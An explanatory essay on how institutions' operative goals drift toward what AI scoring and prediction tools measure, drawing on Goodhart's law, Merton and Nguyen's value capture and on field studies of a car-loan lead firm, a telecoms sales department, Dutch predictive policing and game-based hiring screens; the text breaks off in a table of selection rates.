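# When institutions reshape their goals around what AI systems can measure and do

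## What it means for an institution's goal to follow its tools

The tools an institution uses can change what it works towards. An agency, school or company may adopt a system to score, sort or process its cases, and some years later spend its staff time and money on whatever the system handles well, while its official purpose stays the same. Artificial intelligence has made such systems common, but the pattern is older than computers, and one of the best-studied examples began with a magazine.

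Before *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, the schools had different missions. Some emphasized academic research, others corporate practice or service to the underserved communities around them. The magazine's formula gave most weight to the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and student interest. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recounts the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's finding that most schools gave up their earlier missions and rebuilt admissions and teaching around the formula.

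### Stated goals, operative goals and drift

An institution's *stated goal* is the purpose given in its laws, mission or policy documents. Its *operative goal* is the purpose its decisions, budgets and rewards actually serve. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew this distinction in 1961, with hospitals as his main example, and called stated goals "official". The quotation site Quotewise reproduces a definition of operative goals as "the ends sought through the actual operating policies of the organization".

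Perrow, as quoted on Quotewise, thought official goals were vague on purpose. He explained that they leave open how to choose among the ways of reaching them and which goal comes first when there are several. Kerr (1975), writing on reward systems, gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care." Hardly anyone objects to that goal until it is put in its operative version, which has to specify where the money will come from.

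Some gap between the two kinds of goal is normal, because a mission statement cannot settle every priority and people lower in the organization have to settle the rest. In the hospitals Perrow studied, some groups of staff pursued ends that had little to do with patient care, teaching or research. A benefits office that has always put speed above accuracy may deserve criticism, but its goal has not changed.

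*Goal drift* is a change in the operative goal that nobody with the authority to change it decided on. Showing that it happened requires evidence from at least two dates and some evidence about who decided what in between. A goal can drift even if nobody changes their mind about what matters. Nguyen points out that the law school administrators may have kept their own values and only given in to incentives. But their schools' admissions decisions and budgets still changed, and these make up the operative goal.

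### Three things that resemble it

Most institutional purposes are hard to observe, so institutions use a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure instead. A benefits office cannot see directly whether it has relieved hardship, but it can count payments. The *validity* of a measure is how well it captures what people say it captures, and a proxy can have low validity from the start. Low validity is a measurement error, and it can occur even when the institution's goal has not changed.

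The two differ in how the institution treats the proxy once its faults show. Nguyen describes someone who wants to be healthier in a broad sense and buys a step counter because "more steps" is an easier target for daily life. After a few months, this person asks whether the walking has helped and keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly, so the broader aim still determines the target. Other people forget to ask, and Nguyen reports hearing from wearers who took up a tracker for health or happiness and found years later that doing well by its numbers had crowded out everything else.

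Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for when people forget that a measure only represents something and treat it as the thing itself, as when a manager takes the customer survey score to be customer satisfaction. Experiments have produced it even in managers whose pay did not depend on the measure. This change in people's thinking can lead to goal drift, which is a change in an institution's conduct. But an institution can also drift when everyone in it knows that the measure is not the goal.

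*Gaming* is raising a measured number without advancing the purpose behind it. For example, a caseworker might split one application into two to record two completed cases. Kerr collected examples of systems that reward behaviour managers want to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. These managers still want to achieve the original purpose, and would be annoyed to learn what they are rewarding. If they find out and keep the rewards in place, the institution's operative goal has started to shift towards the number. To notice gaming or this shift, an institution needs an *audit measure*, an independent measure of the same purpose that nobody is rewarded for raising, such as follow-up calls to a random sample of claimants.

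An institution may also change its goal openly. A parliament can instruct a benefits agency to recover overpayments before it speeds up new claims. Many people may think the new priority is wrong, but someone with the authority to choose it did so, and they can hold that person to account. Some cases are harder to classify. A board that approves a software contract has decided to buy software, but whether it has also decided to shift the work towards what the software does well depends on what it knew and discussed. Similarly, a law school made an authorised change if its governing body voted to chase the ranking, but it drifted if the change came about through a hundred separate admissions decisions. The goal can also come first, as when managers who already want a new priority bring in a tool and blame it for the change.

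### Older accounts of the problem

Sociologists described something close to goal drift long before anyone could automate a decision. The usual starting point is Robert Merton's 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), which describes *goal displacement*, where a means, such as a rule or a count, becomes an end in itself. Merton argues that a bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it demands strict devotion to its rules. It rewards those who conform with promotion by seniority and a pension, and it instils more devotion than the work strictly needs, as a margin of safety. Officials then come to treat the rules as absolute and cannot adapt to cases the rule-makers never imagined.

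Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen had declared his intention to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau counted the Antarctic voyage as absence from the United States, although Balchen had sailed under the American flag as a member of an American expedition. This is an anecdote rather than a measurement, but it illustrates a useful mechanism. An institution cannot simply remove the devotion to rules that fails in unusual cases, because that devotion also makes it efficient in ordinary ones.

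The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. His example was the school achievement test. Scores may be a good indicator of general attainment under ordinary teaching, but once raising them becomes the goal of teaching, they measure attainment less accurately and the teaching gets worse.

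Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart traces it to a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, in a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). Central banks had picked monetary targets because of their statistical relationships with other quantities, and those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 gave reason to expect some breakdown, but it looked worst in the very series the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart therefore remarked, in what he meant as a humorous throwaway line, that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Steele's *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) adds a point that readers often miss, which is that the law concerns real regularities that depended on the institutions operating while the data came in.

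Both adages describe a measure losing its validity under pressure, but neither implies that the institution's purpose has changed. A central bank whose target stops working can drop the target and still want stable prices. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that a number and a purpose will diverge, but it doesn't predict which of the two the institution will then follow.

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes four largely independent streams in an organisation: problems, solutions, people with time to give, and occasions on which the organisation has to decide something. On the textbook view, by contrast, an organisation has a problem, looks for solutions and picks one. In the paper's model, a budget round or a hiring meeting is a can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they are carrying. A solution is somebody's product,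 and a computer is, in the paper's phrase, "an answer actively looking for a question". Somebody already has, likes or sells the computer, and the organisation works out afterwards what it is for.

The paper is also known for its computer simulation, which gives less support than one might assume to the idea that solutions go in search of problems. The simulation had ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. For simplicity, it replaced the stream of solutions with a coefficient, fixed at 0.6 in the reported runs, that scaled down everyone's effort, so no solution in the model goes in search of a problem. The idea rests on the paper's verbal theory, which is based largely on seven studies of universities.

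Cohen and colleagues suggest that such an organisation "discovers preferences through action", which complicates the study of goal drift because a goal that was never settled cannot have drifted. They thought this condition described part of almost any organisation and was especially visible in public and educational ones, where many of the disputed automated systems operate. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that an earlier goal existed.

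Nguyen's idea of *value capture* is the most recent of these and the closest to goal drift. It occurs when an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still forming works in a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of them, often a number. The agent adopts that version unmodified, and it comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that area. Nguyen counts groups as agents, and cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report on how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to climb the list, although a higher place brought no money or other concrete reward. If that account is right, value capture can occur without incentives.

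The variant Nguyen calls *application capture* matters particularly for institutions. People keep describing their values in the same words but judge success by the metric. For example, a scholar still professes to care about truth but judges the year by citation counts. In an institution, application capture would change the operative goal but not the mission statement, so an outsider who read the documents would find nothing wrong.

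### What automated tools add

Nguyen's step counter also shows how new technology can make only some things easier to measure. Manufacturers know how to build a cheap watch that counts steps, but not one that registers the calm of paddling across a lake or the company of a team. Before such watches, every benefit of exercise was about equally tedious to record; the watches removed the effort for only one. AI does this to institutions on a larger scale, making some things much easier to measure or do and leaving others as hard as before.

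The automated systems fall into two groups, which public debate often confuses. Some follow fixed rules written by people, such as an instruction to flag any claim where two income figures disagree. Others are learned models, which derive their scoring from past data. A learned model needs a *target variable*, the quantity its builders train it to predict, and that quantity has to exist in the records. An office that wants to know which claimants will run into hardship may have no record of hardship, so it trains its model on missed appointments instead. Staff then get quick, precise predictions of missed appointments rather than of hardship.

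*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) argues that the tendency for goals to follow tools is built into optimisation. A system that optimises needs a definite target, so its builders supply a stand-in for the value they care about, and over time the stand-in can displace that value. The paper borrows an example from the political scientist James Scott. In the eighteenth century, German foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth, which made the forest easy to count. Timber output rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the soil degraded, disease and storms did more damage, and the harm became visible only after several generations. The argument is by analogy and includes no evidence about any office that uses AI, but the example shows that a number can look excellent for a long time while what it is meant to measure decays.

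Cheaper measurement can also give an institution better measures. A language model can read every free-text complaint an agency receives, which few agencies could afford to pay people to do, and this richer measure might replace a cruder one. Whether that helps depends on what remains expensive, such as a home visit, which still takes an afternoon of staff time.

A small calculation separates the effect of the tool from the effect of the count. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review files and help people claim benefits. Each job takes one hour, and the team does 50 of each. A new tool then cuts the time for a review to 0.1 hours, while helping a person still takes an hour. If *r* is the number of reviews and *c* the number of claims, the limit on the team's time changes from *r* + *c* = 100 to 0.1*r* + *c* = 100.

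| How the team uses its 100 hours | Reviews | Claims | Cases handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, half the hours on each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| With the tool, reviews held at 50 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| With the tool, half the hours on each | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| With the tool, as many cases as possible | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The tool could lead to any of the outcomes in the last three rows. The number of people who get help could nearly double or fall to zero, depending on what the team chooses to count.

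Before the tool, counting "cases handled" was harmless. Every split of the hours came to 100 cases, so a manager who rewarded the total gave nobody a reason to prefer reviews. With the tool, an hour of reviews adds ten cases and an hour of claims adds one, so a manager who keeps the same target now discourages help with claims. A team that passes all its saved time on to claimants scores 145 and looks about a seventh as productive as a team that does only reviews. The second team isn't gaming the target, since all 1,000 of its reviews are genuine. Its move to reviews would be an authorised change if the managers had looked at the table and chosen the bottom row, but drift if the team had gradually moved there because the weekly target counted cases.

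Giving claims more weight solves the problem less well than one would hope. If each claim counts as *w* cases, the total score is 1,000 + (*w* − 10)*c*. The score is then highest with no claims when *w* is below 10, and with no reviews when *w* is above 10. Only a weight of exactly 10 favors neither service, and that figure becomes 20 if the next version of the tool halves the review time again. A minimum for each service is more reliable than any weighted total.

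Real teams seldom end up in the bottom row, because files run out, the thousandth review probably finds less than the tenth, and someone complains about the closed claims desk. The arithmetic shows the direction of the pressure on institutions, but only evidence from actual institutions can show how far they yield to it.

### Four questions for any case

Whether a particular institution has drifted, and whether its tool is to blame, comes down to four questions.

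1. *What was the goal before?* The mission statement answers this only in part. Earlier budgets, staffing and performance targets show the operative goal, and sometimes they show that there was no settled one.
2. *What could the tool measure or do?* The answer should cover whether it was a fixed rule or a learned model, what the target variable was if it had one, and which parts of the work it left as expensive as before.
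3. *What changed in decisions and resources?* A new dashboard is weak evidence. Hours, money, promotions and the kinds of people who get served are better.
4. *Would it have changed without the tool?* A budget cut, a new law or a target that managers already had in mind can produce the same shift. Similar institutions that never adopted the tool offer one comparison, and the order of events offers another: if the claims desk lost its staff a year before the software arrived, the software did not close it.

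## Three field studies: a car-loan project, a sales department and a police force

Budgets and staffing records can show that an institution's operative goal changed, but they rarely show how. People change a goal in meetings and emails, one definition at a time, and the files often contain only the final version. An ethnographer, who spends months inside an organisation watching people work, can record who proposed each definition, what obstacles it faced and why people said they accepted it. Researchers have done this in a firm that sells car-loan enquiries, a telecoms sales department and a Dutch police station, as well as in a company that adopted hiring software.

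Ethnography is good at recording the order of events and people's reasons, because the observer can write both down before anyone knows the outcome. It cannot show how common a pattern is. Researchers also tend to write up the case where they saw the most. Passi and Barocas (2019) explain in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that they chose the car-loan project because the work of defining the problem stood out in it, although they saw similar dynamics in several other projects. Ethnography also cannot show what would have happened without the software, because nobody could watch the same sales department or police station without it.

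### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

The firm, which the paper calls CarCorp, belongs to a large American e-commerce and media group. It collects details from people who need a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells the details to car dealers as "leads". One of the two researchers worked on the parent group's data science team for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

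CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. But CarCorp had no record of lead quality, and its staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. Everyone accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, so the business team chose to define quality by whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so a person rejected by one might get a loan from another. The task therefore became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

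To learn which people a dealer would finance, a model needs examples of the dealer's past decisions. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and it knew even less about why. Dealers had little to gain from reporting back. The data scientists said they could not do the matching without this information and told the business team to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

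They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions, but this data was mostly missing too. American law bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, and people had no reason to consent, because CarCorp does not lend. It had only approximate ranges from affiliates and third-party lending agencies, for about a tenth of its leads. Adding the ranges improved CarCorp's predictions of who could get finance. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the rest.

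The suppliers divided credit scores into different ranges. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so the data scientist, whom the paper calls Alex, could not use the ranges directly as categories. The business analysts suggested a way to use only two categories, above 500 and below, because market analysis and word of mouth in the trade indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. By now a good lead was a person with a credit score above 500.

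The threshold removed most of the trouble with overlapping ranges and left the rest in the range 476–525. Half of the 50 possible scores in that range are above 500 and half are not, so the label did not tell Alex which category a person belonged to. Many records fell there, and they mattered most, because the business depended on finding people just above the line. At best, the models separated them slightly better than a coin flip would. Alex also blamed how little other data CarCorp held about each person. Free tax statistics by postal area did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the team could not tell whether it would help without buying it. They decided against buying it, and the project stopped two months later.

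Ron, a business analyst, later explained why the project had failed. He said people with good credit are much alike, but people with bad credit have a thousand different reasons for it, such as gambling or divorce, and CarCorp had no way to record most of them. He thought a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but not one low score from another. This is a sensible account of why credit scores are hard to sort, but the business had set out to learn which people its dealers would want. Ron's explanation suggests that CarCorp needs better credit data, whereas if the obstacle is that dealers don't report their decisions, CarCorp needs to give them a reason to, as the data scientists had originally advised.

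The two versions of the project would also have affected borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost anyone some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the threshold, a person with a score of 490 would have reached none, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the threshold was worse. Matching would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas a threshold might have sent them people they used to overlook. Nobody at CarCorp debated the choice in these terms. They chose the threshold because of missing data, cost and the difficulty of the modelling task.

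All this happened before deployment, so CarCorp's operative goal did not change and no borrower lost a loan because of the model. The case shows an earlier stage, when a tool's builders decide what goal it will serve if it works. The people who made each substitution had a reason for it and were doing their jobs. Passi and Barocas describe the goal as "stable yet elastic" and reject the idea that it became a completely different one. But if the model had worked, CarCorp could have started turning away everyone with a score below 500 without anyone having asked whether it should.

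### What a chain of proxies loses

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies: a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the person's chance of finance, which stood in for quality. Such a chain can lose more than any single link suggests. Suppose that each proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and that the relationships are linear and each proxy is tied to the earlier quantities only through its neighbour. The correlations then multiply:

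| Substitutions made | Correlation with the original quantity | Share of its variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 64% |
| Two | 0.64 | 41% |
| Three | 0.51 | 26% |

These figures are invented, and a late proxy with its own direct link to the original would track it more closely than they suggest. The danger is that a team tends to compare each new proxy with the last one, finds 0.8 every time, and sees no reason for alarm. CarCorp could check credit ranges against the little it knew about who got finance, but it had no separate measure of lead quality.

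Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same kind of substitution outside the car trade. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects and a hypothetical one. The interviewees judged a target variable by five criteria: validity, simplicity, how well a model could predict it, portability and the resources required. If a candidate failed one of these, they might *swap* it for a different outcome, which they judged by the same criteria. Sometimes they combined several outcomes into a single target. In these terms, CarCorp's team swapped its target when it found it had no data on the dealers' decisions.

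Guerdan and colleagues compare this work to what the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss called bricolage, making things from whatever is to hand. In traditional measurement theory, an analyst decides what to measure and then designs a test for it, but data scientists usually start with existing records and have to find a use for them. The researchers partly defend this practice, because improvising sometimes leads to good solutions that nobody would have planned, and some data scientists abandon a project when no available target is good enough.

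Validity is the only one of the five criteria that ties the target to the purpose. A target can do well on the other four and still measure the wrong thing, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to stand for the patient's need. Predictability is much easier to check than validity. A data scientist can see a model's accuracy the same afternoon, but testing validity may require the same missing data that led to the swap. This would push data scientists towards targets that the records predict well, though fifteen people's accounts of their own work cannot show how often that happens.

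### The sales department that pretended

Nobody ever used CarCorp's model in their daily work. At a large telecoms company, by contrast, managers introduced predictive models into the sales department, and its account managers eventually lost their jobs. Stella Pachidi, Hans Berends, Marleen Huysman and Samer Faraj followed the change for two years and described it in *Make Way for the Algorithms* (2021).

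*Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016), an earlier paper from the same research, describes how the department worked. Account managers for large customers looked after 15 to 20 each and visited them often. Those for smaller businesses worked in pairs that shared 250 to 300. The company paid a yearly bonus for reaching revenue targets. It based the targets on how much each set of customers might spend, which the account managers argued about every year. The operative goal was therefore revenue from the start. Knowing the customers well was a means to that goal, although the account managers had built their working lives on it.

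Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), a summary from the lead author's own institution, describes some of what that knowledge involved. The company's 100 or so account managers took their contacts to lunch and sporting events and kept track of their families. The new models were meant to find sales opportunities in large sets of past data instead. The data scientists who introduced them did not know how selling worked.

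The account managers disliked the change but did not openly refuse it. They said they were using the predictions but mostly worked as before, probably expecting the fashion to pass. The researchers call this *symbolic conformity*. The data scientists concealed how little the account managers used the models and declared the project a great success. Because the account managers told management that they used the models and the data scientists said the models worked, management introduced them fully, which made the account managers redundant.

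*Make Way for the Algorithms* describes the outcome as a change in the department's *regime of knowing*, its term for the shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who has the authority to decide. At the start, a good account manager understood a customer through long personal contact, but by the end, knowing a customer meant having a model's prediction from a large dataset. Neither group had managed to combine the two kinds of knowledge. In *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*, Pachidi and Huysman (2024) attribute this failure to fundamentally different views of knowledge, which made it harder for the groups to work together.

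Management had the formal authority to make this change and made it deliberately, but based the decision on misreporting by two groups of its own staff. The researchers warn of managers making radical changes "without any real evidence" that the new way of knowing works better than the old. Comparing sales between account managers who used the predictions and those who did not might have supplied such evidence, but the comparison would have been unreliable because the non-users also claimed to use them.

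The case fits poorly with the idea that an institution drifts towards whatever its tool does well. Hardly anyone was using the predictions when management judged them a success, so the models' real abilities could have had little influence on the decision. Management was persuaded by a story about the models that nobody in the department had an interest in correcting. Managers may also have welcomed a smaller sales force, but a study of one department cannot show how much that mattered.

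### The police station that stopped using its predictions

The opposite happened at a Dutch police station, where staff overruled the model and their managers did not notice. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports the study, and Lauren Waardenburg's dissertation covers it at greater length. Waardenburg followed the intelligence department, a group of about 15 people at a station in a large city, for 31 months from October 2016 to April 2019. The study draws on 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews.

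The police had built a machine-learning model, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), to help managers send patrols where they would do the most good. Waardenburg (2021) explains in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* that the model divided the country into small squares and predicted whether a given type of crime would happen in each square within a two-week period. It used 47 variables, such as the average house price, the number of one-parent households and the time since the last burglary. The developers trained it on offences such as burglary, car theft and robbery, which happen often and usually get reported, so there was plenty of data. To prevent profiling, they left out data about individuals.

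Intelligence officers acted as intermediaries between the model and the police managers. Before CAS, they had a low-status back-office job looking up information in databases for their colleagues. After a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy suggested that these officers add local knowledge to the predictions and explain them. The data scientists agreed, and assumed the officers could do this with only the maps and access to the police databases, without understanding how the model worked.

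At first the officers simply passed the predictions on. For each weekly overview, someone had to choose a time slot from a menu 168 times and type up what the map displayed. The police managers ignored the lists, which were long and gave no reasons. CAS was in use before the researcher arrived, so the account of these first months relies partly on the officers' memories.

To give better advice, the officers wanted to know why a square turned red. If a prediction was based on past burglaries, they could suggest a patrol, but if it was based on the wealth of the area, warning residents to fit better locks might make more sense. One officer said that even knowing the top three variables behind each prediction would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered for a particular square. They maintained that the model's workings were probably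 too complex for people to follow.

That is a surprising thing to say about CAS, which used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. If *p* is the probability of a crime, a standard logistic regression with 47 variables has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

where each *x* is the value of a variable for the square and each *b* is a weight that the model has learned. Each product *bx* is that variable's contribution, so a short program could sort them and print the three largest. The result would have needed care, because variables such as house prices and household types overlap, and a large contribution is not a cause. But it was roughly what the officers had asked for. Waardenburg treats the model's opacity as a barrier that they could not cross, while acknowledging that CAS was a relatively basic system. Much of the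 barrier seems to have been organisational. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

The officers also found what looked like errors. CAS often predicted burglaries for the morning, and the officers looked through old reports and worked out a likely reason. If a family had been out from 08:00 to 18:00, the report gave the whole period, and the model seemed to count the burglary at 08:00. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. Another time, an officer wrote that CAS predicted thefts from cars in places where cars could not go, and was told that the place was in fact a parking area.

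The officers had more success with the police managers, who said they wanted short, concrete advice. The officers cut the overview from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and removed predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in an area that had had none the week before. They added what they knew about the housing and the neighbourhood, and sometimes the names of possible suspects, although the developers had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling.

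The managers liked the new version and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 percent in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. Internally, the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. The fall is weak evidence that the predictions worked. Waardenburg notes that burglars may have been moving to cybercrime. An award for the largest reduction will also go to a station that had an unusually good year, whatever tools it used. The managers were also by then acting on a list that people had heavily edited.

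Eventually the officers stopped relying on CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that stored and coded police reports and calculated when past crimes had happened. It contained no learned model and could not make predictions, but the officers could see how it reached its results. They formed their own view of a problem, at most checked it against CAS's output, and put a recommendation, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, on a single slide. Their head of department advised them not to explain their reasoning to the managers. The managers tended to look at their phones during explanations, but they usually followed the recommendations.

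The intelligence officers used to think good work meant answering a colleague's question correctly, but came to think it meant having an opinion and getting it adopted. One of them said with satisfaction that the department had "a seat at the table". Another change was in how patrols used burglary predictions. An officer recalled that a prediction used to be little more than a hint to drive around the area. Later, patrols had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing.

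The station still aimed to send police where they were most needed, but the power to decide where that was had shifted towards intelligence officers in a back office. The model helped cause this shift, even though its predictions came to play little part, because it gave those officers a reason to be involved in the decisions. Nobody with authority over the station had decided to replace CAS with their judgement. At regional and national meetings towards the end of the fieldwork, intelligence officers from other stations also stressed the need to substitute their own judgement for the predictions. An inspector checking CAS for bias would have had to visit such a station to learn that patrols were following the officers' judgement instead.

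## Hiring: what screening software did to the meaning of fairness and quality

In 2018 a large consumer-goods company in Europe began using online games to decide which graduates to consider for its trainee programmes. More than 10,000 people applied each year for about 100 places, and the company hoped the games would make selection fairer. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, report on seven months of fieldwork at the company, which they call MultiCo. They watched 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and interviewed candidates, recruiters and staff of the games' vendor, which they call NeuroYou. Unlike CarCorp's unfinished model, MultiCo's was used to reject real applicants, and people in the company came to disagree about what a fair decision was.

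### Fairness before the games

MultiCo's human resources (HR) team saw itself as the guardian of fairness, which it defined as keeping personal bias out of decisions. Its staff removed résumés from selection events so that managers would assess candidates blind. They ran training on unconscious bias and asked managers to explain rejections for poor "cultural fit". They expected an unbiased process to bring in a more diverse workforce, including people who thought differently.

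The managers who assessed candidates joked about the "bias-police" but mostly agreed with them. After dismissing an old-fashioned British candidate as soon as he walked in, one manager admitted this to the panel and invited colleagues to challenge the verdict. Managers thought choosing people on ability would give them better teams. Nobody had yet needed to say what to do when treating everyone identically conflicted with using the best evidence about a particular person.

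The researchers began observing in October 2018, just after the launch. Their account of earlier agreement therefore relies on interviews, company documents and behaviour they saw once the games were in use, and it may leave out older disputes.

### What the match score measured

In autumn 2017 HR picked 40 top-performing employees by their appraisal scores and asked them, along with more than 350 current trainee candidates, to play the games and record video answers to interview questions. NeuroYou's software assessed more than 150 skills and traits, such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. MultiCo's data scientists then built an algorithm that identified the top performers' traits and gave each applicant a percentage showing how closely the applicant's traits matched them.

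The target was therefore resemblance to 40 people MultiCo already rated highly. Appraisal scores usually come from managers, whose judgement MultiCo had bought the software to correct. Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024) built an interactive simulator of hiring models to demonstrate this kind of problem, in which the choice of target introduces bias before anyone collects data or trains a model.

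Forty people is also a small sample for comparing 150 traits. If an analyst accepts any difference that chance would produce one time in twenty, the comparison will yield an average of 7.5 false differences (150 × 0.05), even if top performers are no different from anyone else. Analysts can correct for this, but a percentage looks just as exact when they haven't.

The pilot was weaker evidence for HR's case than it seemed. Assessors had favoured extraverts, yet the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee, and HR managers cited this at every final panel as an example of bias. But suppose assessors accept people who are either very able or very outgoing. The quieter people they hire will tend to be more able, because they had to get in on ability alone. The best performers could then be quiet even if an outgoing manner helped a little in the job.

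HR kept people involved at every stage. Its staff scored the videos themselves because they thought the automatic scores were unreliable, and senior managers made the final choice. But in the first round, HR staff rejected applicants whose game scores fell below a fixed threshold, so managers never assessed them.

### How HR's version of fairness prevailed

One sales manager wanted to hire an intern who had already done well in the job, but couldn't because the intern had scored 30 percent in the screening games. "Our human assessment should be leading," the manager argued. HR answered that everyone had to meet the same standard. Other managers feared they would end up "cloning people". Some began to look for qualities they thought the games missed, such as whether a candidate let others speak.

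HR did not strictly follow its own standard. The management programme in Germany attracted so many applicants that recruiters could require an 85 percent match, but the British supply programme had too few to be so selective. Recruiters also passed people who were a point short. The HR manager worried about these exceptions and asked the data scientists for thresholds that would vary between programmes but stay fixed for a whole recruitment season, in order to have "a super fair process". A programme short of applicants could then have a lower threshold, provided that it was set in advance and applied to everyone.

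MultiCo came across some evidence about the scores by accident. One group of candidates had reached the next stage without going through the algorithm, and one of them received an offer although the current rule would have rejected him. Human assessors also turned down candidates with 92 percent matches. The HR manager concluded that either the people or the software must be wrong, while the manager in charge of the data scientists suspected the people. MultiCo could have found out by letting through a few low scorers at random and comparing their later work with that of high scorers.

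One applicant with a very low score opened a second account and scored highly. HR rejected him for seeking an unfair advantage, which was consistent with its rules. But a score that changes so much between attempts may be a poor measure of lasting traits. Practice could also explain the change, in which case the games favoured anyone who had played something similar before.

The 2019 paper leaves these disputes unresolved and calls its findings preliminary. The research grew into a three-year study of the vendor and its main client, reported in van den Broek's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022). According to Umeå University's *AI and fairness* (2023), an announcement of a talk by van den Broek, HR responded to the conflict with hiring managers by redesigning the tool and keeping the decisions automated, rather than making the score advisory.

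Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman's latest account, *Is There Fairness in AI?* (2025), concludes that introducing AI crowded out the experts' ways of being fair and favoured HR's. It attributes this to a growing symbiosis between HR's professional mandate and the AI procedures, each of which helped to legitimise, shape and protect the other.

The earlier fieldwork suggests how this could happen. Because HR was responsible for fairness, it had the right to choose the tool and set the threshold. The tool gave HR a number and a uniform procedure, so a manager who disputed a score now seemed to be asking for special treatment. When the scores caused trouble, HR was also the department that could have them adjusted, and it did so to suit its own idea of fairness.

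Software does not always push experts aside in this way. Developers building a hiring system for a large international organisation set out to exclude the hiring experts, but over two years the two groups settled on a practice that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Experts may therefore regain influence over how a system predicts performance without gaining a say in what counts as fair treatment.

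### A good applicant, according to a vendor's model

The company pymetrics sold game-based screening to large employers on a much greater scale. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

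If both groups carry equal weight in training, an ideal model of this kind gives an applicant with game results *x* the score

*p*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) / (*e*(*x*) + *d*(*x*))

where *e*(*x*) is how common those results are among the chosen employees and *d*(*x*) is how common they are in the database. In the vendor's standard analysis, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, which here means that the applicant's results are more common among the employees than in the database. Job performance matters only if the client picked its employees for it. The people in the database did not do the job badly; most never did it at all, so the model has no examples of failure to learn from. The employees also got their jobs under the old hiring process, and whatever that process favoured can become part of the score.

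Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) argue in *Hiring as Exploration* that hiring algorithms that learn from past examples select from groups with proven track records, so the employer learns little about anyone else. They built a résumé-screening algorithm that also gives candidates credit for their statistical upside, meaning how good they might turn out to be when little is known about people like them. MultiCo's managers had a similar worry about cloning, and this algorithm shows that cloning comes from the chosen objective, not from automation itself.

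Pymetrics defined fairness numerically. American regulators look for *adverse impact*, which occurs when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and chance is an unlikely explanation. The company tried to remove such differences from its models, and its researchers found none that would prompt scrutiny when they pooled all applications. Bommasani and colleagues also found none in the pooled data, but they did find some when they examined positions separately.

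| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall selection rate (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
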